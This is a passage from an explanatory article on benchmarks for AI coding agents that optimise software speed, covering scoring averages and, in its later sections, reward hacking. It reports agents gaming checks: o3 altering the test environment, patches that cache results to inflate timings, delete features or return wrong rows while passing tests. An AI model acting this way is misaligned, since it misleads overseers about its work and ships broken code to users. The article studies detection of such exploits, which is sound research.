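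The K in "@K" is the number of attempts, and p is 0.95 unless the name includes another value. The main GSO score is Opt@1, the share of tasks an agent passes in a single attempt. Shetty and colleagues estimated it from three attempts at each task.

Extra attempts cannot lower an agent's Opt@K score. If an agent had a 20% chance of passing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. For o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Opt@K rose from under 4% with one attempt to over 12% with eight and about 15% with ten. Eight attempts would have given about 25% if the agents had the same 3.5% chance of passing every task on each attempt. The shortfall suggests that the successes were concentrated on a few easier tasks, and that the agents could not pass many of the others however often they tried.

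Several short attempts solved more tasks than one long attempt. Shetty and colleagues compared eight attempts of up to 50 steps with one attempt of up to 400, so both had the same maximum number of steps. With o4-mini, the eight short attempts solved 8.8% of tasks and the single long one solved 2.0%. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 11.8% and 5.0%. One reason is that agents often stopped early. Even with 200 or more steps available, 75% of attempts ended before step 100.

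Opt@K gives credit if any of the K attempts passes, but a user would have to work out which one. Timing the candidates is easy, but finding out which of them break something is harder without GSO's hidden tests. Opt@10 therefore measures what an agent can produce and may overstate what a user could get from it.

Ma and colleagues score only one attempt per task for a similar reason. Maintainers do not have time to review several competing pull requests for the same change. An agent can also try several edits within a single attempt and submit the best.

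### The share of the expert's saving recovered

A third option is to compare how much time the two patches save:

share recovered = (B − A) ÷ (B − E)

An unchanged program gets 0%, a patch as fast as the expert's gets 100%, and a patch that slows the program down gets a negative score. In the customer example, the expert saves 9 of the 12 seconds. An agent that cuts the runtime to 4 seconds saves 8, so it scores 8/9, or 89%.

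| Patch | Expert's speedup | Agent's speedup | Pass at p = 0.95 | SR | Saving recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer script, unchanged | 4× | 1× | No | 0.25 | 0% |
| Customer script, 4 seconds | 4× | 3× | No | 0.75 | 89% |
| Customer script, 2.4 seconds | 4× | 5× | Yes | 1.25 | 107% |
| pandas-50524 | 20.5× | 2.3× | No | 0.11 | 59% |
| pandas dictionary task | 1.38× | 1.98× | Yes | 1.43 | 180% |

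Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* and call it "fraction of speedup recovered". Their tasks come from a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than 3 over 21 records. Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks gives an agent the training script from one record and measures what fraction of the next record's time saving the agent achieves. As in GSO and SWE-fficiency, the researchers reran the human versions on the hardware they used for the agents.

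Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human saving on average. When Zhao and colleagues gave o3-mini an outline of the human change in pseudocode (simplified code for human readers), it recovered about 40%. With two written explanations as well, the best result was 46%.

SR would have been a poor choice for this competition. Going from 45 minutes to 3 is a 15-fold improvement, or about 1.15× for each new record. An agent that returned the old script unchanged would therefore have had an SR of about 0.87 on a typical task. It gets zero by the researchers' measure, which also allowed them to report that DeepSeek-R1, when given hints, sometimes did worse than if it had left the script unchanged.

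The share of the expert's saving that the agent recovers is a less suitable measure when the expert's speedup is very large. If the expert makes a program 1,000 times faster and the agent makes it 10 times faster, the agent recovers 90% of the saving but has an SR of 0.01, because its version takes 100 times as long as the expert's. Which figure is fairer depends on the use. Somebody who runs a 1,000-second job once a day gets most of the benefit from cutting it to 100 seconds. A company that wants to process as much data as possible on the same machines would care much more about the remaining factor of 100.

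The ratio also becomes unstable when the expert's saving is very small, because the formula divides by it. If the expert had cut the customer script from 12 seconds to 11.88, a timing error of 0.12 seconds in the agent's runtime would change the result by 100 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues excluded one record whose improvement came entirely from a newer version of PyTorch. When they ran the scripts from before and after that record on the newer version, they found no reduction in training time, so the formula would have divided by nearly zero. The ratio would be just as unreliable for many SWE-Perf tasks, where the expert's gain is often close to zero on ordinary cloud machines.

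Dividing by the base runtime instead avoids this instability. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which has 32 tasks, scores each correct program by the fraction of the base runtime it saves, or zero if it is no faster. A 2× speedup earns 0.5. SWE-Perf's score is similar but deducts for timing noise. The customer script would get 0.67 at 4 seconds, but a reader couldn't tell from that score alone that an expert had reached 0.75.

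## Combining many tasks into one score

GSO produces 102 pass-or-fail results for each agent, and SWE-fficiency produces 498 speedup ratios. A leaderboard ranks agents by a single number, and how a benchmark averages its results can determine which agent comes first.

GSO's score is the percentage of tasks passed. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 42, which gives it 41.2%. SWE-fficiency takes the harmonic mean of the ratios, after raising any SR below 0.001 to that floor:

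score = 498 ÷ (1/SR₁ + 1/SR₂ + … + 1/SR₄₉₈)

Each 1/SR is the agent's runtime divided by the expert's. A task where the agent matches the expert's runtime adds 1 to the sum in brackets, a task with an SR of 0.5 adds 2, and a task with an SR of 0.01 adds 100. A larger sum means a lower score. Compared with matching the expert, beating the expert on a task lowers the sum by less than 1, however fast the agent's version is, while falling behind can raise it by up to 999.

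### The case for a harmonic mean

Ma and colleagues call the harmonic mean the most appropriate average for speedup ratios and cite two articles about comparing computers. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, starts from the premise that the faster computer is the one that finishes the same work in less time. In Smith's example, three computers each run two programs of 100 million arithmetic operations. The means in the table are in millions of operations per second.

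| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Program 2 | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total time | 1,001 seconds | 110 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 3 finishes in 1/25 of the time Computer 1 takes, yet Computer 1's arithmetic mean speed is ten times higher. Only the harmonic mean agrees with the total times, because it equals the total number of operations divided by the total time.

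The other article, Eeckhout's *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup* (2024), recommends in its title an "equal-work (or equal-time)" harmonic mean for speedups. The equal-time version applies when every program takes the same time before the change. The two one-second tests in the earlier example meet this condition, and their harmonic mean matched the fivefold slowdown.

This reasoning partly applies to ratios of speedups, because an SR is a speedup measured from the expert's version instead of the base program. The harmonic mean of the SRs therefore compares total times for a user who would spend equal time on every task with the experts' patches installed. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, recommends weighting programs by how often people run them, and accepts equal time on one chosen computer as a fallback.

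But Smith also says to average results before comparing them with a reference, whereas SWE-fficiency compares first and then averages. Suppose the expert speeds up two ten-second programs by 2× and 10×, while the agent speeds them up by 10× and 2×. Both cut the total from 20 seconds to 6. The agent's SRs are 5 and 0.2, and their harmonic mean is 0.38. If the agent's patches were the reference, the expert would score 0.38 too, so each would appear less than half as fast as the other. Averaging first, as Smith recommends, would give both a score of 1.

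The geometric mean also gives 1 here, whichever version is the reference. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended it for results that have already been divided by a reference. Smith replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it doesn't follow total time. In the table above, it gives Computers 1 and 2 the same score, although one takes nine times as long.

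If SWE-fficiency's raw runtimes were added together, one task would account for about 12% of the total before optimisation, because the longest workload takes 257 seconds and the average is 4.47. A workload's length depends partly on how many repetitions the annotators wrote into it, so length is a poor reason to give a task extra weight.

A compromise would be to divide the harmonic mean of the agent's speedups over the base program by the experts' harmonic mean, which is 2.64×. This follows Smith's order and treats every task as taking the same time on the base program. An agent that changed nothing would score 1/2.64, or 0.38, and no single failed patch could dominate the result.

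### The floor and the extreme case

Suppose an agent matched the expert on every SWE-fficiency task except the one with the 249,000× expert speedup, and left that program unchanged. Without the floor, the task would add 249,000 to the sum, and the agent would score 0.002. With the floor it adds 1,000:

498 ÷ (497 + 1,000) = 0.333

An agent that equals the expert on 497 of 498 tasks therefore scores a third of what it would get for equalling the expert on all of them. Beating the expert on the other 497 can't fully make up for the remaining task. Even if those 497 programs took no time at all, that one task would keep the sum at 1,000 and the score at 0.498.

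Other averages give this agent very different scores, as shown by comparing it with a second invented agent that reaches exactly half the expert's speed on every task.

| Average | 497 tasks at parity, one at the floor | Half the expert's speed on all 498 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.986 | 0.5 |
| Median | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share passed at p = 0.95 | 99.8% | 0% |

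An earlier version of Ma and colleagues' paper had no floor. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0.007 in that version and 0.043 in the current one, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0.041 to 0.116. For both models, the shares of patches that failed the tests, slowed the program, sped it up or beat the expert stayed the same to the nearest percentage point.

In the earlier version, Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.047. Yet Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed the tests on fewer tasks (19% versus 35%) and beat the expert on more (33% versus 20%). It now ranks well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The floor can't be the only change, because a floor can only raise scores and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell to 0.024.

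### What a failed patch costs

Because SWE-fficiency scores a failed patch as an unchanged program, the cost of failure depends on how much the expert gained.

| Expert's speedup | SR of a failed patch | Amount added to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.38× | 0.72 | 1.38 |
| 5× | 0.20 | 5 |
| 20.5× | 0.05 | 20.5 |
| 1,000× or more | 0.001 | 1,000 |

On the task with a 5× expert speedup, a correct patch that makes the program 1.2 times as fast gets 0.24, barely more than the 0.20 for a patch that breaks it. A correct patch that slows the program slightly, to 0.9× its original speed, gets only 0.18. GSO gives all three patches no credit. Most maintainers would rather have a slightly slower program than a broken one, but neither benchmark reflects this.

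The two rules also favour different levels of risk. Suppose that on this task an agent can submit either a safe patch with a 3× speedup or a risky rewrite that will either match the expert or break the program. Under SWE-fficiency's rule, the safe patch adds 1.67 to the sum, where lower is better, while the rewrite adds 1 if it works and 5 if it doesn't. The rewrite is therefore the better choice on average only if it works more than five times in six. Under GSO's rule, the safe patch scores zero, so the rewrite is worth trying if it has any chance of working.

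The size of the workload also affects the penalty for a failed patch. In the customer library, the index cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 500 for 1,000 records and about 1,000 for 2,000. If a workload timed only this operation, doubling the number of records would roughly double both the expert's speedup and the penalty for failure, even though the programming problem would be the same.

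### Reading Claude Opus 4.5's score

Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest score in the current paper, at 0.225. Its median SR was 0.986, so half its results were about as fast as the expert's or faster. It beat the expert on 212 tasks, or 43%, and failed the tests on only 9%. In a blog post of February 2026, Ma and colleagues called the results "a wake-up call" and wrote that top agents had achieved less than 0.23 times the speedup of human experts. Readers could wrongly take this to mean that Claude's typical patch gave less than a quarter of the expert's speedup.

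These figures are consistent, because the harmonic mean depends so heavily on the worst results. A score of 0.225 means that the sum is 498/0.225, or about 2,213. If every program took one second with the expert's patch, the whole set would take 498 seconds with the experts' patches and 2,213 seconds with Claude's. Chen and colleagues found that one task, with an SR of 0.00134, added 746 of those seconds. They call a task's share of the sum its score weight, and this task's was 33.6%. Removing it gives

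497 ÷ (2,213 − 746) = 0.34

One result out of 498 therefore cut the score by about a third. In each of the eight submissions that Chen and colleagues examined, the ten worst tasks carried at least 58.5% of the weight. Removing Claude's ten worst tasks would raise its score to at least 0.53.

The paper doesn't report what went wrong on the worst task. Only 1% of Claude's patches made a program slower, so most likely the expert's patch made this program hundreds of times faster and Claude's either failed the tests or had little effect.

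Comparisons with other benchmarks can mislead for the same reason. The earlier version of Ma and colleagues' paper contrasted GPT-5 mini's SWE-fficiency score of 0.019 with the 62.6% of tasks the model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, but the first figure is a harmonic mean of ratios and the second is a share of tasks. GPT-5 mini beat the expert on 13% of SWE-fficiency tasks, which is a fairer comparison with 62.6%. The gap is still wide, but it is about fivefold rather than thirtyfold.

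Later scores need the same care. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 0.348 for MiniMax M3, a model released in June 2026. The rise from 0.225 is only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.5 would have gained by avoiding its single worst result. MiniMax also ran the test itself, with different agent software and tighter limits (two hours, one processor core and 2 GB of memory) than Ma and colleagues set.

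### How the two leaderboards rank the same agents

Chen and colleagues compared the eight submissions that appeared on both leaderboards at the end of April 2026. Each combines the OpenHands agent software with a different model. The table gives each submission's score, with its rank among the eight in brackets. The last column uses the harmonic mean with a much higher floor of 0.5.

| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | Median SR | Tasks with SR above 1 | SWE-fficiency, floor 0.5 |
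|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% (1) | 0.155 (3) | 1.006 | 258 | 0.952 (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% (2) | 0.148 (4) | 1.004 | 259 | 0.944 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% (3) | 0.225 (1) | 0.986 | 212 | 0.904 (3) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% (4) | 0.102 (7) | 0.993 | 235 | 0.888 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% (5) | 0.116 (5) | 0.858 | 164 | 0.767 (7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% (6) | 0.106 (6) | 0.919 | 185 | 0.818 (6) |
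| GPT-5 | 6.9% (7) | 0.157 (2) | 0.950 | 228 | 0.867 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% (8) | 0.031 (8) | 0.497 | 38 | 0.613 (8) |

Eight submissions form 28 pairs, and the two leaderboards rank 9 of those pairs in opposite order. Two random rankings would disagree on 14 pairs on average. Five of the 9 disagreements involve GPT-5, which is second on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO.

The benchmarks use different tasks, so some disagreement would be normal under any scoring rule. Chen and colleagues isolated the rule's effect by rescoring the agents' existing results. When they scored SWE-fficiency's results by the share of tasks on which the agent matched the expert, the two benchmarks disagreed on 6 pairs instead of 9. When they instead applied the harmonic mean to GSO's results, the benchmarks disagreed on 11 pairs.

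If the harmonic mean measured a stable difference between agents, using it on both benchmarks should have brought the rankings closer together. With only eight submissions, a change from 9 to 11 is weak evidence, but one would expect it if each ranking depended on a few tasks that happened to go badly.

A few tasks carry most of the weight in the score. Across the eight submissions, the worst task carried between 6.3% and 33.6% of the weight, the worst five between 31.4% and 73.1%, and the worst ten between 58.5% and 82.8%. With equal weights, any ten tasks would carry 2%.

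Chen and colleagues chose the floor of 0.5 to balance penalties with rewards. Relative to parity, beating the expert subtracts less than 1 on any task, and with this floor, falling behind adds at most 1. The change altered the rank of six of the eight submissions and reversed the order of 8 of the 28 pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, and GPT-5 from second to fifth. The new order differs from GSO's on only three pairs, all among Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.

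They offer this as a test of how sensitive the ranking is and do not recommend a floor of 0.5. It would be a poor choice for a leaderboard because it ignores all differences below half the expert's speed. On pandas-50524, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patch and an unchanged program would both count as 0.5. The experts' median speedup is above 2×, so on more than half the tasks an agent would have to exceed half the expert's speed to score higher than an unchanged program.

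GSO's ranking can depend on very few passes, which is a different weakness. GPT-5.2 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 by one task, and Gemini 3 Flash is ahead of GPT-5 by three. On SWE-fficiency, by contrast, GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 47 more tasks than Claude Opus 4.5, but its score was a third lower.

### Should severe failures count heavily?

Chen and colleagues accept that penalising severe slowdowns is a reasonable choice for a benchmark. For a user who depends on all the operations, the slowest ones can account for most of the waiting time. If each program takes a second with the expert's patch, the hypothetical agent that matches the expert on 497 tasks makes this user wait 1,497 seconds, 1,000 of them for a single operation. The agent that is half as fast everywhere makes the user wait only 996 seconds. The first agent still scores higher on both the median and the share of tasks passed.

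Smith makes a related point with Amdahl's law, which holds that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took. If two programs take equal time and one becomes infinitely fast, the total time only halves. An average that keeps rising as the fast program gets faster overstates what the user gains.

This defence holds only if the user spends equal time on every task with the experts' patches installed. Suppose two programs take 10 seconds each, and the expert cuts the first to 0.01 seconds (a 1,000× speedup) and the second to 5 seconds (2×). A user who spends equal time on both must run the first program 500 times for each run of the second. If an agent leaves the first program alone and matches the expert on the second, the harmonic mean is 2/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.002. That score is fair for a user who runs the first program that often. Somebody who runs each program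 once waits 15 seconds with the agent's version and about 5 with the expert's, so the agent's version is about a third as fast.

A "severe failure" in SWE-fficiency also usually means that the agent missed a large gain, not that it made the software worse. A patch that breaks a program scores no lower than no patch at all. A rule designed to penalise damage would compare the agent's version with the base program and score a broken program below an unchanged one.

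Chen and colleagues recommend publishing each task's weight in the score and choosing an average that suits the purpose. Some users need a strong penalty for the worst cases, while others would learn more from the median speedup or the share of tasks on which an agent matches the expert.

### How much a fresh run could change the score

When Ma and colleagues timed the same patches again, the scores varied by less than 0.5%. (Those scores match the earlier version of the paper, which explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is twice its current one.)

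With a harmonic mean, rerunning a model on one task can change its score far more than timing noise does. If Claude Opus 4.5 had matched the expert on its worst task, its score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34. If it had fallen to the floor on one task where it had matched the expert, it would have scored about 0.155, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and slightly behind GPT-5. One attempt per task isn't enough to tell how common such swings are.

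Some newer benchmarks have the agent attempt each task several times. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page describes 34 long tasks, some of them in performance engineering, that each model attempts five times. The score is the average over all attempts, and the leaderboard also reports the best and worst of the five. Each attempt earns between 0 and 100%, so one very bad attempt out of 170 can lower the average by at most 0.6 percentage points. Epoch AI also tracks DeepSWE, which runs its full set of tasks four times and publishes a confidence interval for the variation between runs.

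Repeating all of SWE-fficiency would be expensive. In 2025, Ma and colleagues spent about $510 running Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 100-task subset, which suggests roughly $2,500 for the full set. A cheaper first step would be to repeat only the few dozen tasks with the largest expert speedups, where a failed patch lowers the score most. Researchers would need to choose these tasks before seeing an agent's results, because repeating only the tasks that had gone badly would tend to raise the score by luck alone.

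## Telling a specialised optimisation from an exploit

Benchmarks score a patch by the software's measured running time, which an agent can shorten without making the software faster for its users. Researchers call such a patch an exploit, or reward hack, because it lacks the general improvement the task asks for. But a sound optimisation may also help only on some inputs, so the two can be hard to tell apart.

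Suppose the test file for the customer library happens to be sorted by customer number, so duplicate records sit next to each other. One agent adds a quick check that lets the library compare each record only with the one before it if the file is sorted, and otherwise work as before. Many companies export their records in this order, so many users benefit and nobody gets a wrong result. Another agent notices that the first half of the test file contains no duplicates, and makes the library skip the first half of every file. A third agent stores the finished list after the first timed run and returns it on later runs. Its results are correct, but someone who runs the script once a day waits as long as they did before the change.

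A patch is a specialised optimisation rather than an exploit if the program still gives the right result on every valid input and the saving carries over to the inputs that users have. The check for sorted files meets both conditions. Skipping half of every file breaks the program for other users, and storing the list saves time only in the harness.

### Which inputs a gain has to cover

Experts also write specialised optimisations, such as the numpy change that favoured small arrays and the pandas change that favoured long tables. Ma and colleagues give a third example, numpy pull request 18324, which did not improve performance on larger workloads but removed a bottleneck that users had run into. SWE-fficiency's rules therefore allow an agent to tune code for inputs of a particular size or data type.

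Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERFOPT-Bench* that a gain from such tuning should count only if it survives when equivalent inputs replace the benchmark's own. A developer may tune code to suit typical inputs, but if an agent builds the benchmark's data or expected answers into the program, the gain disappears when the data change. The benchmark consists of 12 C programs with deliberate inefficiencies, and it measures speedup against the original program rather than an expert's patch.

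What counts as "equivalent" is partly a matter of judgement. The gain from numpy's small-array change carries over to other small arrays but not to large ones, so whether the change is a specialised optimisation or an exploit depends on whether the task includes large arrays. Cui and colleagues accept that designers have to choose between measuring one concrete workload and a family of workloads.

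GSO uses hidden tests to measure performance across a family of workloads, while SWE-fficiency measures it on a single workload. A correct but narrowly specialised patch can therefore break GSO's rules while complying with SWE-fficiency's.

### Cases on either side of the line

Whether a patch counts as a specialisation or an exploit can depend on the benchmark's rules. In the matplotlib rotation task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patch beat the expert's by reusing the last rotation matrix. The patch is correct for every angle because it recalculates the matrix whenever the angle changes. Some real programs repeat an angle, such as an animation that turns a shape by one degree per frame. This makes the patch a legitimate specialisation under SWE-fficiency's rules, even though it saves no time when the angle keeps changing.

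In the experiments for *PerfAgent*, GPT-5.1 found a different shortcut on the same task. Its patch only stored the requested angle and postponed the matrix calculation until other code needed the result. The workload never used the result, so the calculation never ran. An automatic judge classed this as an exploit. Postponing work is a legitimate technique, and it could save time in a program that rotates a shape several times before drawing it. But a program that draws the shape after every rotation would do the same work slightly later. The verdict seems right, because the measured speedup depended on the workload never using the result.

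Other patches return wrong results. Shetty and Jain (2025), two of GSO's creators, report in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* that agents overfit to the tests and even delete features. One of their cases comes from Datasets, a library for handling machine-learning data. Users can select rows by number, and if the numbers are consecutive, the library can take a single slice of the table, which is about 100 times faster than collecting the rows one by one. The expert's patch compares every number with a running count to confirm that they are consecutive, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's patch checked only the first, middle and last numbers, so it can return the wrong rows.

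For the selection 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, the three numbers checked are where they would be in an unbroken run. The library therefore returns rows 0 to 4, and the user gets row 3 instead of row 7 without any warning. GSO's tests used consecutive, reversed and random selections, and none of them revealed the fault. A random shuffle of 1,000 rows would pass the three-point check only about once in a billion attempts, but a user who replaced one bad row in a long selection would very probably get the wrong data.

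In another case, the task was to speed up the creation of certain models in Pydantic, a library that checks whether data have the right form. Pydantic was slow because it examined the whole chain of function calls to find which part of the program had requested a model. The developer fixed this by looking up only the relevant caller. A Gemini model instead deleted the step that used this information to register each new model under its name. Creating models became almost instant, but Python could no longer save them to a file, because saving depends on the registration.

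Timing the Pydantic patch on new inputs would not have exposed it, because the patch does make creating any model of this kind faster. Exposing it required a test of saving, which GSO's tests for the task didn't include. The test for equivalent inputs that Cui and colleagues propose therefore covers only the second of the two conditions, and a benchmark still needs broad correctness tests for the first.

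A GPT-5 patch to numpy's exponential function is harder to judge. The task involved half-precision numbers, which are 16 bits long, so there are only 65,536 of them. GPT-5 calculated the exponential of every one in advance and looked up the answers in a table. Shetty and Jain object that this speeds up only the case that some tests use. The objection is weak because the expert also added code specifically for half-precision numbers, and the table works for all of them.

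Their other objection is stronger. The patch replaced numpy's function with a wrapper that lacks some of the original's behaviour, so programs that rely on the missing behaviour could break. Putting the same table inside the existing function might have been an acceptable optimisation.

The most extreme case is clearly an exploit, because OpenAI's o3 altered the test environment so that the timing no longer measured the code the model was supposed to optimise.

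### Stored results and repeated timing

PerfAgent reports that most of the exploits it found on SWE-fficiency involved caching, or storing a result for later use. In one experiment, GPT-5.1 could submit up to five patches per task and received only timings as feedback. It matched the expert on 62 of 100 tasks, but PerfAgent's exploit detector flagged 18 of those patches. Fourteen of the 18 kept results or other information from one call to the next. In one pandas task, the workload repeatedly removed missing values from the same table, and the patch just stored the answer and reused it.

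Caching is a normal way to make software faster, and Ma and colleagues include it among their categories of expert optimisation. It helps when a user's program makes the same request many times, but not when the user makes the request once and only the harness repeats it to get a steady average.

A cache can still inflate the measured speedup when each repetition starts in a new process, as in SWE-fficiency's harness, because a single repetition can contain many calls. Suppose a repetition makes 100 identical calls that take 10 milliseconds each, and returning a stored answer takes 0.01 milliseconds. The cache cuts the repetition from 1,000 milliseconds to about 11, an apparent speedup of 91×, but a user who makes one call still waits 10 milliseconds.

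PerfAgent solved this by giving the agent a script that timed only the first call. When the experiment was repeated, the number of flagged patches fell from 18 to 3. The share of tasks on which the agent matched the expert fell from 62% to 49%, but with flagged patches excluded it rose from 44% to 46%, so the drop came almost entirely from false gains. Timing one call is noisier than averaging many, but the added variation averaged less than 3% of the runtime.

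Timing only the first call also misses the benefit of caches that would help real users. If the workload repeated inputs about as often as users do, only useful caches would improve the score. Such a workload would take more work to write, because someone would have to find out how people use the library.

### HackDetector

The GSO team responded to these problems with HackDetector, an automatic judge that Shetty and Jain introduced in November 2025. For each patch, they assemble a file with the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short rubric that distinguishes improvements from exploits. GPT-5 examines the file several times independently and gives a verdict with reasons each time. The majority verdict is final, and its share of the votes measures confidence, so a four-to-one split would give 0.8.

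When run on recent models' attempts at all the GSO tasks, the judge flagged an average of 30% per model as exploits. Some of these failed the correctness tests anyway, but 18% of all attempts passed the tests and were still flagged. For o3, this figure was as high as 30%. The tests therefore caught only about two fifths of the patches the judge flagged.

GSO's speed requirement removed most of the remaining exploits, because they did not make the program fast enough. Only 1–5% of attempts were exploits that also reached 95% of the expert's performance. These are the ones that affect GSO's main score, and they amount to one to five passes per model on the benchmark's 102 tasks.

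The leaderboard can now show scores with the flagged passes removed. With this adjustment, o3 fell from second place to sixth, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth. The 2025 models passed so few tasks that a handful of exploits could make up a large part of a score.

Shetty and colleagues were more optimistic in the original GSO paper, six months earlier. They had seen agents tailor code to the inputs in the visible test, but reported that their "test suite currently detect[s] such issues". The later results show that the correctness checks alone missed many such patches, and that the full procedure still missed some.

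The 30% figure does not measure how often models try to cheat, because the judge examines finished code, which seldom reveals the agent's intent. The three-point check in Datasets could be a deliberate trick or a careless shortcut that a human programmer might take. The patch returns wrong rows either way, so a grader doesn't need to know which it was, but anyone who uses the figure as evidence about a model's honesty does.

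### Does the judge penalise unfamiliar methods?

GSO is supposed to accept any legitimate method, but its judge is shown the expert's patch before deciding whether another patch is legitimate. The judge may therefore take the expert's solution as the standard for a genuine improvement and treat differences from it as signs of an exploit. Shetty and Jain's explanations of the numpy, Datasets and Pydantic cases all contrast the agent's patch with what the developer did or suggested. In the numpy case, at least, that contrast makes a table of precomputed answers look more suspicious than it is.

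There are also good reasons to show the judge the expert's patch. It shows which part of the program was slow and what a real improvement there involves. Without it, the judge might not realise that a patch which deletes a troublesome step has avoided the problem instead of solving it.

Taking several votes doesn't answer the objection that the expert's patch can mislead the judge. If each of five independent verdicts had a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the patch misleads the judge, it will probably do so in the same direction every time, and all five votes would then agree on the wrong answer with a confidence of 1.

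Shetty and Jain do not publish error rates for the judge. They tuned it by checking hundreds of the exploits it had detected. This is a good way to find false alarms, though they don't report how many they found. It can't reveal exploits that the judge missed, because they checked only patches it had flagged.

PerfAgent's results put a rough upper limit on the rate of false alarms. The researchers combined GSO's judge and SWE-fficiency's automatic check into one detector, and reviewed every flagged patch by hand. On GSO, GPT-5.1 with the full PerfAgent system matched the expert on 45 tasks, and the detector flagged five of those patches. Even if all five flags were mistaken, the detector would have wrongly rejected only 11% of the successful patches. On the SWE-fficiency subset, it flagged one out of 75. A judge with a strong bias against unfamiliar methods would probably have flagged more,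 unless nearly all of these patches resembled the expert's.

The limit is much weaker for other models. The detector flagged six of the ten GSO tasks on which Kimi K2 with OpenHands matched the expert. Most of these are probably real exploits, but the counts alone can't rule out a serious bias.

The evidence on missed exploits is indirect. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with TRACE, a collection of 517 records of agents' work covering 54 types of exploit, in which GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the exploits. HackDetector may do better because it has a rubric and the expert's patch, or worse because optimisation patches are long and technical. If it misses a similar share, the adjusted scores still include a fair number of exploits.

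Researchers could test the objection directly with little effort. They could collect patches that experienced developers consider sound but that use a different method from the expert's, such as o4-mini's rewrite of frame counting in Pillow, and run the judge on each one with and without the expert's patch. If the judge rejected more of them when given the expert's patch, the objection would be correct. Adding known exploits to the collection would show how many more exploits the judge misses without that patch.

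### Scores with the exploits removed

PerfAgent reports results on both benchmarks before and after removing flagged patches. The table shows the share of tasks on which each agent reached at least 95% of the expert's speedup. The results in the second row were measured with the script that timed only the first call.

| Model and agent | GSO, all passes | GSO, exploits removed | SWE-fficiency subset, all passes | SWE-fficiency subset, exploits removed |
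|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenHands | 20.6% | 19.6% | 27% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1, timing feedback only | 33.3% | 29.4% | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1, PerfAgent | 44.1% | 39.2% | 75% | 74% |
| Kimi K2, OpenHands | 9.8% | 3.9% | 26% | 22% |
| Kimi K2, PerfAgent | 10.8% | 5.9% | 46% | 32% |

The adjustment hardly changes the comparison between GPT-5.1's agents, but it greatly affects Kimi K2's results. With PerfAgent, Kimi K2 loses 14 of its 46 passes on the SWE-fficiency subset, while GPT-5.1 loses one of 75. The unadjusted scores therefore make the two models look much closer than they are.

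The feedback an agent receives may also matter. On GSO, GPT-5.1 with OpenHands lost one of its 21 passes. With repeated timing feedback it lost four of 34, and with the full PerfAgent system it lost five of 45. An agent that keeps trying for a faster time has more chances to find both exploits and real improvements. The numbers are small and each result comes from a single run, so they don't show this reliably.

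### Hidden workloads

GSO guards against narrow patches mainly through hidden tests. These caught an o4-mini patch to a numpy function that pads text to a given width. The patch was fast only when its input arrays had matching shapes, as in the visible test, and it failed on other inputs.

Specialisation to the visible workload also affected PerfAgent, which chooses between its own attempts by timing them on that workload. On seven GSO tasks, OpenHands produced a successful patch and PerfAgent did not. On three of these tasks, PerfAgent's patch did well on the visible workload but worse on the hidden ones. Nothing suggests that these patches were exploits, and a benchmark with only one workload might have passed them.

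The researchers attribute the much lower scores on GSO than on SWE-fficiency to hidden tests. Programming languages explain part of the gap, since many GSO tasks require changes to C or other low-level code. But even on the GSO tasks where the expert changed only Python, PerfAgent matched the expert on 50% with exploits removed, compared with 74% on the SWE-fficiency subset. Hidden tests probably account for some of the remaining difference, but how much is unclear from this comparison because GSO's curators also chose difficult tasks.

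Hidden tests catch an overly narrow patch only if they include an input that it handles incorrectly. The three-point check passed GSO's hidden tests because none of them used an almost consecutive selection. Someone who had read the patch could have written such a test in a minute, which suggests that the judge could propose inputs likely to break a patch, as well as vote on it. The harness could then run those inputs, and a wrong result would show that the patch was incorrect without relying on the judge's opinion.

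A related method is to measure the benefit to a complete program. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues reproduce their early study in which agents optimised 43 GPU operations from KernelBench. The agents saw how fast each operation ran in isolation. The researchers then trained complete models with the new code and measured the training speed. In 73.8% of cases, the isolated operation had become faster but training had not, or the new code did not work in training at all.

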